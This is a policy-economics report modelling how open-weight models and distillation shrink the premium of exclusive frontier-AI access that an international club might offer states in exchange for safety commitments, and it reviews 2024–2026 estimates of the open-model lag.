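# How open-weight models and distillation reduce the value of exclusive access to frontier AI

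## Offering access to frontier AI in return for safety commitments

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not they have been released. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Since the early 2020s, researchers have proposed that governments hosting frontier developers give other states access to the strongest models if those states adopt and enforce safety rules. The participating states would form an access club, sharing frontier AI among themselves and withholding it from everyone else. The club has leverage only while outsiders cannot get models that are nearly as good by other means. Outsiders now have other means because some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and some train new models on the answers of a stronger rival's model.

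### Why safety needs an inducement

In economics, a public good is something that its provider can't stop anyone from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as clean air. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) compares AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health to assess how well the concept fits. It fits closely in one respect, because if a government stops a company from releasing a model that would help someone build a pathogen, people in every country are safer, including those whose own governments regulate nothing.

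A club good also serves many users at once, but its provider can shut people out, as a subscription television channel does. Access to a commercial AI service is roughly a club good, though its computers can serve only so many requests. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that in January 2025 neither OpenAI's ChatGPT nor Anthropic's Claude was offered in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela.

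States have an incentive to free ride on public goods. Suppose ten states can each adopt an AI safety law that costs the adopting state 3 units of income and lowers the expected harm to each of the ten, itself included, by 1 unit. If all ten adopt it, each pays 3 and gains 10. But each state pays 3 for a law that brings it only 1, so it does better by not adopting the law, whatever the others do. Dennis and colleagues describe the same problem in AI governance. They add a motive specific to states with small AI sectors, which may fear that common standards would hold back the domestic industry they hope to build.

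An access club could give states a reason to provide this public good by admitting only those that pass the law. A state would then gain by passing the law if membership, a club good, were worth more than 2 units to it.

### The nuclear precedent

Diplomats and political scientists call a deal issue linkage when a benefit in one area depends on commitments in another. Writers on AI most often cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as an example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. According to Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), many of those states refused to accept a permanent division between states with and without nuclear weapons unless they got something in return, and US intelligence had judged several of them capable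 of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the text, and Article IV of the final version commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses, while states without weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Scholars dispute whether the exchange worked. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them, and Stafford and Trager attribute part of that restraint to civilian assistance. But they also cite a historical account by Swango, who denies that Washington saw the treaty as a trade, since it was willing to help some states that stayed outside the treaty. They also cite several statistical studies which found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to go on to seek weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*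 describes a robust debate over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

Research by Gibbons, which Stafford and Trager cite, found that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join non-proliferation agreements, because after India's nuclear explosion of 1974 most major suppliers made their help conditional on membership. The offer worked when suppliers held to the same condition and a state that refused it had few other places to go. It also helped that much of the technology, even though civilian, was not public. An AI access club would likewise need suppliers to hold to a common condition and the technology to stay out of public hands, and it cannot count on either.

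### Proposals to trade AI for safeguards

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out the fullest version of the bargain, modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core, and most other states could join if they accepted three commitments. First, members would regulate frontier AI at home to common standards aimed at catastrophic risk, for instance by testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and monitoring the large computing providers that developers depend on. Second, the members that profit most from AI would share the gains. Third, all members would work together to prevent non-members from acquiring high-risk systems.

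The sharing is meant to compensate states for the burden of the other two commitments. Recipients, above all in the Global South, could choose from a menu: subsidised access to deployed frontier models, help in adapting those models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, or cash. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe's whole structure depends on hardware, because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the AI chip supply chain and could make exclusion hurt by withholding chips and data centres. Access to models is therefore only part of the offer, and freely available models would weaken that part but not the power to withhold chips. O'Keefe also expects competition from China, which may offer technology with fewer conditions.

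Other proposals vary the terms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them, giving states a legitimate way to obtain technology they could not build. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) focus on the states of the Global Majority and combine redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues mainly survey the options, including making access to AI's benefits conditional on taking part in international safety efforts. They warn that a powerful state could use such conditions to coerce a weaker one. It could also withdraw the benefits after the recipient came to rely on them, leaving the recipient worse off than if it had never joined.

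In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager use a formal model to study the danger of a broken promise. Two states, a leader and a laggard, accumulate AI knowledge over many periods. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states equally. The first state to reach a certain breakthrough makes a lasting gain and the other suffers a lasting loss, but neither knows how far away the breakthrough is. Without an agreement, the two may race. Under the agreement the paper proposes, the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Each time the leader learns something new, it hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

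When the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the deal can depend on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's worked cases, both sides keep the deal if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard would rather race, because it has a fair chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because the laggard is no longer a threat. If the penalty for losing alone falls from 4 to 1, no gap supports a deal, because the leader has too little to fear. The paper is preliminary and uses two players and stylised payoffs, so its particular numbers don't describe real states. The mechanism that carries over is that a leader keeps its promise for as long as the other side could plausibly do without the deal.

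That is a problem for any offer of access alone. Stafford and Trager compare technology sharing with simple payments and find that payments sometimes fail where sharing succeeds. A laggard that accepts payments instead of racing falls further behind each year, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will want to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so the two never reach a deal. For other values of the model's parameters, only payments work. In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could also compensate the laggard by letting it use the technology without learning how it works. If such access behaves like money in the model, it has the same weakness, although they do not analyze that case.

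The model also leaves out the possibility that a third party gives knowledge away, which has since become important. In the model, the laggard gains knowledge only through its own research or a transfer from the leader.

### What a downloader has that a customer lacks

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers or those of a trusted cloud provider, and customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them. An open-weight model's training data and code don't have to be public, and many developers keep them private.

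The difference between using a model through an API and downloading its weights matters most to a government that does not trust the supplier. An API customer sends its questions to someone else's machines, so the provider can monitor the traffic, slow it down, change the model or end the service. Argüello (2025), in *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance*, points out that none of these controls survives the release of weights. A ministry can run a downloaded model on its own premises, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. It can also fine-tune the model by training it further on the ministry's own documents, which may adapt it to a local language or a military task. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts this risk at the centre of its case for caution over releases. If relations with the developer's home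 country collapse, the ministry still has its copy, and it works as well as before.

Dennis and colleagues note that running and building on a free model can still take considerable computing power. A state without chips or engineers may get more from a subsidised API than from downloaded weights. But many states can use the weights. India's government, for example, has made applications built on open-source models a core part of its IndiaAI programme.

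O'Keefe warns that a badly designed sharing agreement would let a recipient leave and keep the model weights, so a prudent club will offer access it can revoke, most likely through an API. Revocability protects the club, but it is what a wary recipient likes least. A free open-weight model may be weaker, but it gives the recipient privacy, control and permanence, which the club cannot safely grant. In economists' terms, publishing the weights turns a club good into something close to a public good, and no condition attached to the model can then bind anyone who already has a copy.

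A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose part of its exclusivity through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival with only customer access can collect a closed model's answers and use them to improve its own model, which it may then release for anyone to download.

### The cost of staying out

Dennis and colleagues list redundancy first among the objections to benefit sharing. If AI spreads quickly through ordinary markets, governments may have little left to share. They observed in early 2025 that most of the world could already use freely downloadable models near the frontier. They were mainly concerned with development policy, and whether a sharing programme would be worth its cost. Redundancy is a more serious problem for a safety bargain, because no one would accept safety commitments in return for access they already have.

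In the ten-state example, if access to the club's models is worth 5 units to a state and no substitute is available, joining brings it 5 units from access and 1 from its own safety law, at a cost of 3. The state gains 3 units overall, so it joins. If a free open-weight model would give it 4 of those 5 units, joining still leaves it with 3, but staying out leaves it with 4, so it stays out. The club's models are as good as before, but the state now has a better outside option, meaning the best AI it can obtain without joining. The access premium, which is the value of club access minus the value of the outside option, has therefore dropped from 5 units to 1. The state needs a premium of more than 2 to join, because joining costs 3 and its own safety law gives back only 1. Whether a real state joins therefore depends partly on how much it would lose by staying out, and for how long.

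## How the access premium depends on the lag

In general, as in the ten-state example, a state joins the club if the cost of its obligations, minus its own gain from the safety it adds, is no more than the access premium. The premium depends on how soon an open-weight model matches what the club offers.

### The condition for joining

*Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) derives the same rule for environmental treaties. In its model, governments link talks on a public good, such as lower emissions, to talks on a club good, such as shared research. The linked treaty is stable if no member would gain more by free riding on the public good than it would lose by giving up the club good. In the ten-state example, a member gains 2 units by repealing its law, so it must stand to lose at least 2 units of access by leaving.

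Carraro and Marchiori also rate how well a club can keep its benefits to itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1, outsiders get nothing, and at 0 they get as much as members. Most technology falls in between, because patents expire and ideas leak.

Economists have studied this kind of deal since the 1990s. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1995) presented a model in which governments stabilize an otherwise unstable environmental agreement by tying it to cooperation on research and development (R&D). In *International Environmental Agreements* (1997), they noted that this works when little of the shared innovation spills over to states outside the agreement.

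The benefit can also be too small to persuade a state to join an agreement. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 2001, *Back to Kyoto* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) used simulations to test whether an offer of joint research could bring it back. The results did not support using such an offer. The finding may not apply to small states without an AI industry, because the United States has a large research base of its own, but it is a reason to estimate the value of an offer before relying on it.

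### Turning a lag into a premium

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. A calculation can convert a lag in months into an access premium. The calculation is this report's own illustration, and its round numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real state.

Relating the access premium to the lag requires a measure of capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their growth can be described by their doubling time, D, in months.

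Suppose the best closed model now has a time horizon of 16 hours, the doubling time D is four months, and open models trail by four months. Four months ago, the best closed model had a horizon of 8 hours, so the best open model has that horizon today. More generally, a lag of L months contains L/D doublings, so the open model's horizon is the frontier horizon multiplied by 2^(−L/D).

Now suppose that the value a state gets from a model is proportional to the model's time horizon. An open model then provides the share 2^(−L/D) of the value of frontier access, and the club's premium is the rest:

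premium = (1 − 2^(−L/D)) × value of frontier access

If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the premium is half the value of frontier access. The table gives the share for other combinations.

| Lag of open models | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16% | 9% |
| 2 months | 29% | 18% |
| 4 months | 50% | 33% |
| 8 months | 75% | 55% |

Each additional month of lag adds less to the premium than the month before. At a four-month doubling time, the first four months of lag add 50 percent of the value of frontier access and the next four add 25 percent, because every four months of lag halves the open model's value relative to the frontier. A club with a lead of a month or two therefore gains more from each extra week than a club with a lead of a year.

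Suppose frontier access is worth 100 units a month to a state, and the obligations of joining leave it 30 units a month worse off, after counting its own gain from the added safety. It joins if the premium is at least 30 percent. That requires a lag of at least about 2.1 months if horizons double every four months, or about 3.6 months if they double every seven. In the ten-state example, access was worth 5 units and joining required a premium of 2 units, or 40 percent, which requires a lag of about three months if horizons double every four.

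Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's results to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and calculates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Under the assumptions used here, those figures imply a premium of 43 percent.

But Mozilla also reports that the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The formula assumes that both grow at the same rate. If they instead kept growing at these rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months and the premium would fall to zero. Mozilla describes its computation as a simplified reproduction, so the rates are a weak basis for a forecast. Still, a club would be unwise to treat today's lag as permanent.

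The share 2^(−L/D) resembles the spillover parameter in Carraro and Siniscalco's work on R&D cooperation. *Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* (El-Sayed and Rubio, 2013) adapts that parameter to measure how much of other countries' research benefits a country outside the agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco set spillovers to outsiders at zero, whereas the equivalent share here is one half when the lag and the doubling time are both four months.

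### Other ways that value could grow

The least certain assumption is that value is proportional to task length. It's a reasonable starting point, since a model that can finish a two-day job saves more labour than one that can only finish a one-day job. But a ministry that mostly translates letters and summarises reports gains little from a model that can complete longer tasks. Engineers can also split some long jobs into short ones that a weaker model can handle.

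The doubling time is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The premium formula is mostly unaffected by this larger error, because it uses only the ratio between two horizons, and an error that scales both equally cancels out. Changing a four-month doubling time by up to 10 percent moves a 50 percent premium to between 47 and 54 percent.

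A larger objection is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He finds much shorter task lengths in data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where work is messier. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If Naam is right, the doubling time that matters to a ministry is longer than the benchmark figure, and the premium is smaller. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), also reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

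Value might instead grow linearly. Suppose frontier access is worth 100 units a month now and that figure rises by 5 every month. With a four-month lag, the access premium is then 20 units a month. A year later, frontier access is worth 160 units a month, but the premium is still 20. The state with net obligations of 30 never joins unless the lag reaches six months, however valuable AI becomes. With exponential growth, the premium doubles whenever the value of frontier access doubles.

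A linear premium's share of total value depends on the score above which a state counts points as useful. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points since January 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158). Suppose GPT-5.5 is the frontier, the open model is as good as GPT-5, and every useful point has equal value.

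One state may benefit from any improvement on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores 126. It gets 32 points of value from GPT-5.5 and 24 from the open model, so its premium is 25 percent. Another state may need AI only for a job that GPT-5 can't do. It gets 8 points of value from GPT-5.5 and nothing from the open model, so its premium is 100 percent. The two states should respond very differently to the same offer, although they face the same capability gap.

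The second state is close to a case in which value appears only at a threshold. Suppose a task is worth 100 units a month to whoever can do it, and a model either can or can't. Before any model reaches the threshold, access is worth nothing. Once a closed model reaches it, the club's premium is 100 units a month for L months, until an open model reaches it too and the premium drops to zero.

With a four-month lag, the state collects 400 units of premium. Obligations of 30 a month would exceed that total after a little over 13 months, so the state might accept a one-year commitment if it could not leave early. If it can leave at any time, it will accept the same terms and leave after four months. The club would have to collect more of what it wants early, or have another threshold ready by then. If a new use of equal value replaced the last one every six months, a four-month lag would give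 the club something exclusive for four months out of every six.

A 50 percent horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so a model with a shorter horizon will often succeed at a task of that length, only less reliably. Mozilla therefore draws too sharp a line for most work when it describes tasks of eight to twelve hours as ones a closed model can do and an open one can't yet. Thresholds are more plausible where a job needs several hard steps to work in sequence and a partial result has no use.

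### One model or a stream of models

If a club shares its best model on the day a state joins and never updates it, open models match that model after L months. If the club instead shares each new model as it appears, the state stays ahead of open models for as long as they lag the frontier. The next table compares the two offers. It assumes that frontier access is worth 100 units a month at the start, that value is proportional to task length, that task length doubles every four months, and that the lag is four months.

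| Months after joining | Value of the frontier | Value of the best open model | Premium from a stream | Premium from one frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 119 | 59 | 59 | 41 |
| 2 | 141 | 71 | 71 | 29 |
| 3 | 168 | 84 | 84 | 16 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

With the stream, the state with net obligations of 30 units a month has no reason to leave, but it would want to leave the frozen deal just before the end of the second month. It would not even accept a binding four-month term of the frozen deal, because the premium over those four months totals about 112 units and the obligations total 120.

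The stream's growing premium shortens the lag that the club needs only if the burden of obligations grows more slowly than the value of access. If obligations stay at 30 units while frontier access doubles in value to 200, the required lag falls from 2.1 months to about one. An obligation such as paying for inspectors might stay fixed in this way. But a state that promises not to use AI for some purpose gives up more as AI gets better. If the burden of obligations doubles along with the value of access, the required lag stays at 2.1 months.

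A stream of AI models also lets the club respond to a broken promise, because there is always another one it can withhold from the state. The deal in Stafford and Trager's model works the same way. After a single transfer of technology, the giver has nothing more to withhold.

### Faster progress, slower progress and pauses

A lag of four months is worth more when AI is improving quickly. If the doubling time shortens from seven months to four, the premium rises from 33 percent to 50 percent, even though open developers still take four months to catch up.

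Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR reviewed the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a seven-month doubling time shortened by the same factors, the premium from a four-month lag would rise from 33 percent to 55 percent, with a range of 40 to 70 percent.

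That conversion is rough, because Anthropic's index does not measure time horizons. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might overstate real improvement. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

The lag may not stay at four months when progress speeds up. METR estimated that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in the company's own development work, though it was very unsure of that number. Open developers can also use AI to speed up their work, and they may have access to many of the same commercial models. If they always trail by one doubling, and the doubling time falls from four months to two, the lag also falls to two months and the premium stays at 50 percent. The premium rises only if the leading developers speed up more than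 their followers, for instance because they keep their best models for internal use.

If progress at the frontier stops, open models catch up and the premium disappears. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the following twelve months. But METR was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

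But a club could stop progress on purpose. Suppose its members agree to pause frontier development for six months for safety reasons, while open developers elsewhere carry on. The best closed model stops improving, so the premium follows the last column of the table above. The state with net obligations of 30 has reason to leave within two months, and by the fourth month the club has nothing exclusive left to offer. Open developers might slow down too if they have been learning from the frontier models' outputs, and the premium would then last longer. Unless they slow down or the leading ones join the pause, a club that relies on access to keep its members can't hold them through a pause longer than the lag.

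### How much a threat to withdraw access can deter

A club also needs members to keep their promises after they join. Its main sanction is expulsion, and an expelled state falls back on its outside option. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, study this problem for a powerful country that threatens to cut foreign firms or governments off from its goods, technology or finance. The targets comply only while they would rather meet the demands than lose access. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) makes the general point that bargaining power depends on the outside option. The country has the most leverage when it controls inputs that many buyers use, that add a lot of value, and that have poor substitutes. Frontier AI could become widely used and very valuable and still give a club little leverage, if an open model a month behind is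 a good substitute.

Even the premium overstates what a state loses when it is expelled for cheating, because expulsion also ends its obligations. Suppose the premium is 50 units a month and net obligations cost 30. A member that secretly ignores its obligations for three months before inspectors catch it saves 90 units. Once expelled, it loses 50 units of access a month but no longer has obligations, so its net loss is 20 a month. The club would have to exclude it for more than four and a half months to leave it worse off than if it had complied. If the premium were only 35, the net loss would be 5 a month and the exclusion would have to last more than 18 months. A premium just large enough to persuade a state to sign therefore won't deter it from cheating unless inspectors catch violations almost at once.

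A leading country can strengthen the threat by adding other penalties to it. Clayton and colleagues find that such a country gets the most leverage by coordinating punishments across as many relationships as it can. If open models trail by one month, the premium for access to frontier models is only 16 units, too little to outweigh obligations of 30. If breaking the rules would also mean losing a supply of AI chips worth 20 units a month more than the state's next best source, the total loss is 36 and the state complies, though more than half of that loss comes from the chips. The leading country could also use the combined threat to back demands unrelated to safety.

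### How many members a club can hold

Each state that adopts the rules improves safety, which is a reason to admit as many as possible. But each new member also brings more users, companies and government offices that can query the club's models. Some may distil those models, so wider access may shorten the lag.

Suppose a club of ten states keeps a lag of six months, and every ten further members shorten it by one month. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real relationship. With a doubling time of four months, the premium is 65 percent with ten members, 50 percent with thirty, 41 percent with forty and 29 percent with fifty. If every state has net obligations of 30, the club can hold 49 members, because a fiftieth would push the premium below what any of them needs to stay.

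The members may want to stop admitting states well before that. When the club grows from thirty states to forty, each of the original thirty loses about 9 units a month. They will agree to the expansion only if the safety rules in the ten new states are worth at least that much to each of them. The new states have no reason to consider that loss when they apply.

Carraro and Marchiori find a similar limit for another reason. In their model, the benefit of membership rises at first as the club grows and then falls, because members share a technology that gives them a market advantage over outsiders, and that advantage disappears if everyone has it. Carraro and Siniscalco note in their 1997 survey that it can then be best to turn some willing states away. An AI club could face both problems at once if members value access partly because their rivals lack it.

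Obligations also burden the club members. Carraro and Marchiori prove that, in their model, a linked treaty never attracts more states than an agreement on the club good alone would. Companies and governments that profit from selling frontier access lose some customers when they attach conditions, so they may oppose doing so. In El-Sayed and Rubio's model of climate research, countries that must coordinate their research spending form a stable agreement of six members at most, and only three when a lot of knowledge leaks out. If members only have to share information, every country joins, but the agreement achieves little. The countries in this model are identical and the cost functions are simple, so the exact numbers don't transfer to AI, but the trade-off between how much a club requires and how many states join likely does.

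The trade-off with distillation applies only to models that the club would otherwise keep to itself. If a company already sells a model worldwide, a distiller can buy access like anyone else, and adding a few governments as customers will hardly change the lag. The danger of shortening the lag is greatest for models that developers restrict to a small group, which are also the models for which a club could offer the largest premium.

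### What the illustration leaves out

The formula treats open-weight models as the only alternative to the club. A state may also be able to buy a closed model from another country, and its outside option is whichever of the two is better. If a rival supplier trails the club by one month and asks for no safety commitments, the premium is 16 percent even if open models trail by four months. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this situation with the United States and China as the two suppliers. When their products are close substitutes, each has a motive to make the other's less attractive, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips to its rival or pressing other countries not to buy the rival's technology. Countries that deal with both suppliers can gain from this competition because they have an alternative to each. A club could ask its members not to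 use a rival's models, but it would struggle to check whether anyone had downloaded an open-weight one.

Side payments are missing too. If the premium is 16 and net obligations cost 30, the club could make up the difference by paying the state 14 units a month. Buchner and colleagues explain that governments rarely do this in climate talks because states that would receive money have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and states that would pay have a reason to understate their gains.

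The formula also leaves out security ties. An ally that depends on a leading state for its defence may accept obligations that the AI offer alone would not justify. A state that fears the supplier may refuse an offer that looks profitable, because the supplier could later revoke access. Frontier access can also come with advantages besides capability, such as technical support, which would raise the premium.

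Finally, the premium varies between states. A state that lacks the chips or engineers to run an open model well might get only half its potential value. With a lag and doubling time of four months, its outside option is then worth 25 units instead of 50, and its premium is 75. Another state may have fewer uses for advanced AI, so that frontier access is worth 50 units a month to it instead of 100. If its obligations still offset 30 units a month, it will join only if the lag is at least about 5.3 months. At a lag of four months, the second state would therefore leave the club, while the first would stay.

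## How far open-weight models have trailed since 2024

Estimates from 2026 put the lag at anywhere from about two months to eight or more. With a fixed doubling time of four months, the premium could therefore be anywhere from less than a third of the value of frontier access to most of it. Estimates differ widely even for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in April 2026, is 2.2 months behind the closed frontier by one method and about eight months behind by another. Most of the difference comes from how each method chooses the closed model for comparison and whether the test questions were public. The estimates count only closed models that companies had released, so the lag behind unreleased models can only be longer.

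### Lag and gap

A chart of the best closed and best open-weight models' scores over time can show both the capability gap and the lag between them. Each line rises in steps, because the best score changes only when a developer releases something better. The capability gap is the vertical distance between the lines on a given day, and the lag is the horizontal distance, meaning how long ago the closed line first rose above the open line's present level.

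In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6, which was 7.8 points below the 159.4 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Closed models had passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. On 28 May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was therefore 191 days behind, or a little over six months.

A club cares more about the lag, because it shows how long an exclusive capability lasts. But researchers can measure the lag only after open models have matched a capability, so nobody can yet measure how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

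Both measures need a single score for each model, although evaluators rarely run every model on the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Most of the recent estimates borrow a solution from education. Item response theory, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The simplest version gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

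p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses a similar statistical model to put AI systems and benchmarks on one scale.

### How each study computes its figure

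In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME's report on the estimate gave the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. The gap varied widely between tests. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by 6 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

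In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open models took to match closed models on each ECI score that both had reached, going back to January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months (reported as three in Epoch's headline), with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was about 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if its score was within statistical noise of the closed model's. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

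Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times, repeating some and leaving out others, and recomputed every score each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

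Other estimates use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results, and the company replaces the tests as models improve. For each leading open model, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the earliest closed model with the same index score. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) trailed by 9.8 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, trailed by 2.2 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, trailed by 3.4 months.

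The company also has a Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it because its scale stays the same over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a closed model first matched or exceeded its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December, no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

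Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons instead of test scores, which gave its estimate of 4.4 months.

The longest recent estimate of the lag comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It tested the DeepSeek model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning that their questions aren't public. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. At that difference, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

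By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own, more favorable results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself more cautiously estimated a lag of three to six months.

| Study | Date | Open model or models | Method | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by TIME | 2024 | Best open models | Time taken to match closed models | Public | About a year |
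| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models since January 2023 | Distance between ECI lines, ties count as matches | Mixed | 3.5 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open model on each day of 2026 | Daily look back along the ECI line, ties count as matches | Mixed | 4 months, 8 points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Item response theory, five domains weighted equally | Two of nine held out | About 8 months |
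| DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparison with closed models' scores | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months (DeepSeek's own estimate: 3 to 6) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Earliest closed model with the same Intelligence Index score | Mixed | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models with METR results | Trends fitted to time horizons | Mostly private | About 4.4 months |
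| Raschka | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | First closed model at the same Progress Index score | Mixed | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | First closed model at the same Progress Index score | Mixed | 175 days at release |

### Which closed model counts as the match

TIME puts Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months behind closed models, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. Both figures can be right because they appear to count from different models. The 16 months run from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to Meta's release of Llama, which was better than the original GPT-4. The 71 days match the gap between the releases of GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4's lead over open models therefore lasted more than a year, but when it ended, open models were only about two months behind the newest closed ones.

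Epoch AI scored Llama 3.1 405B at 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, at 130. Epoch treated the difference as noise under its tie rule, so by this third estimate the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

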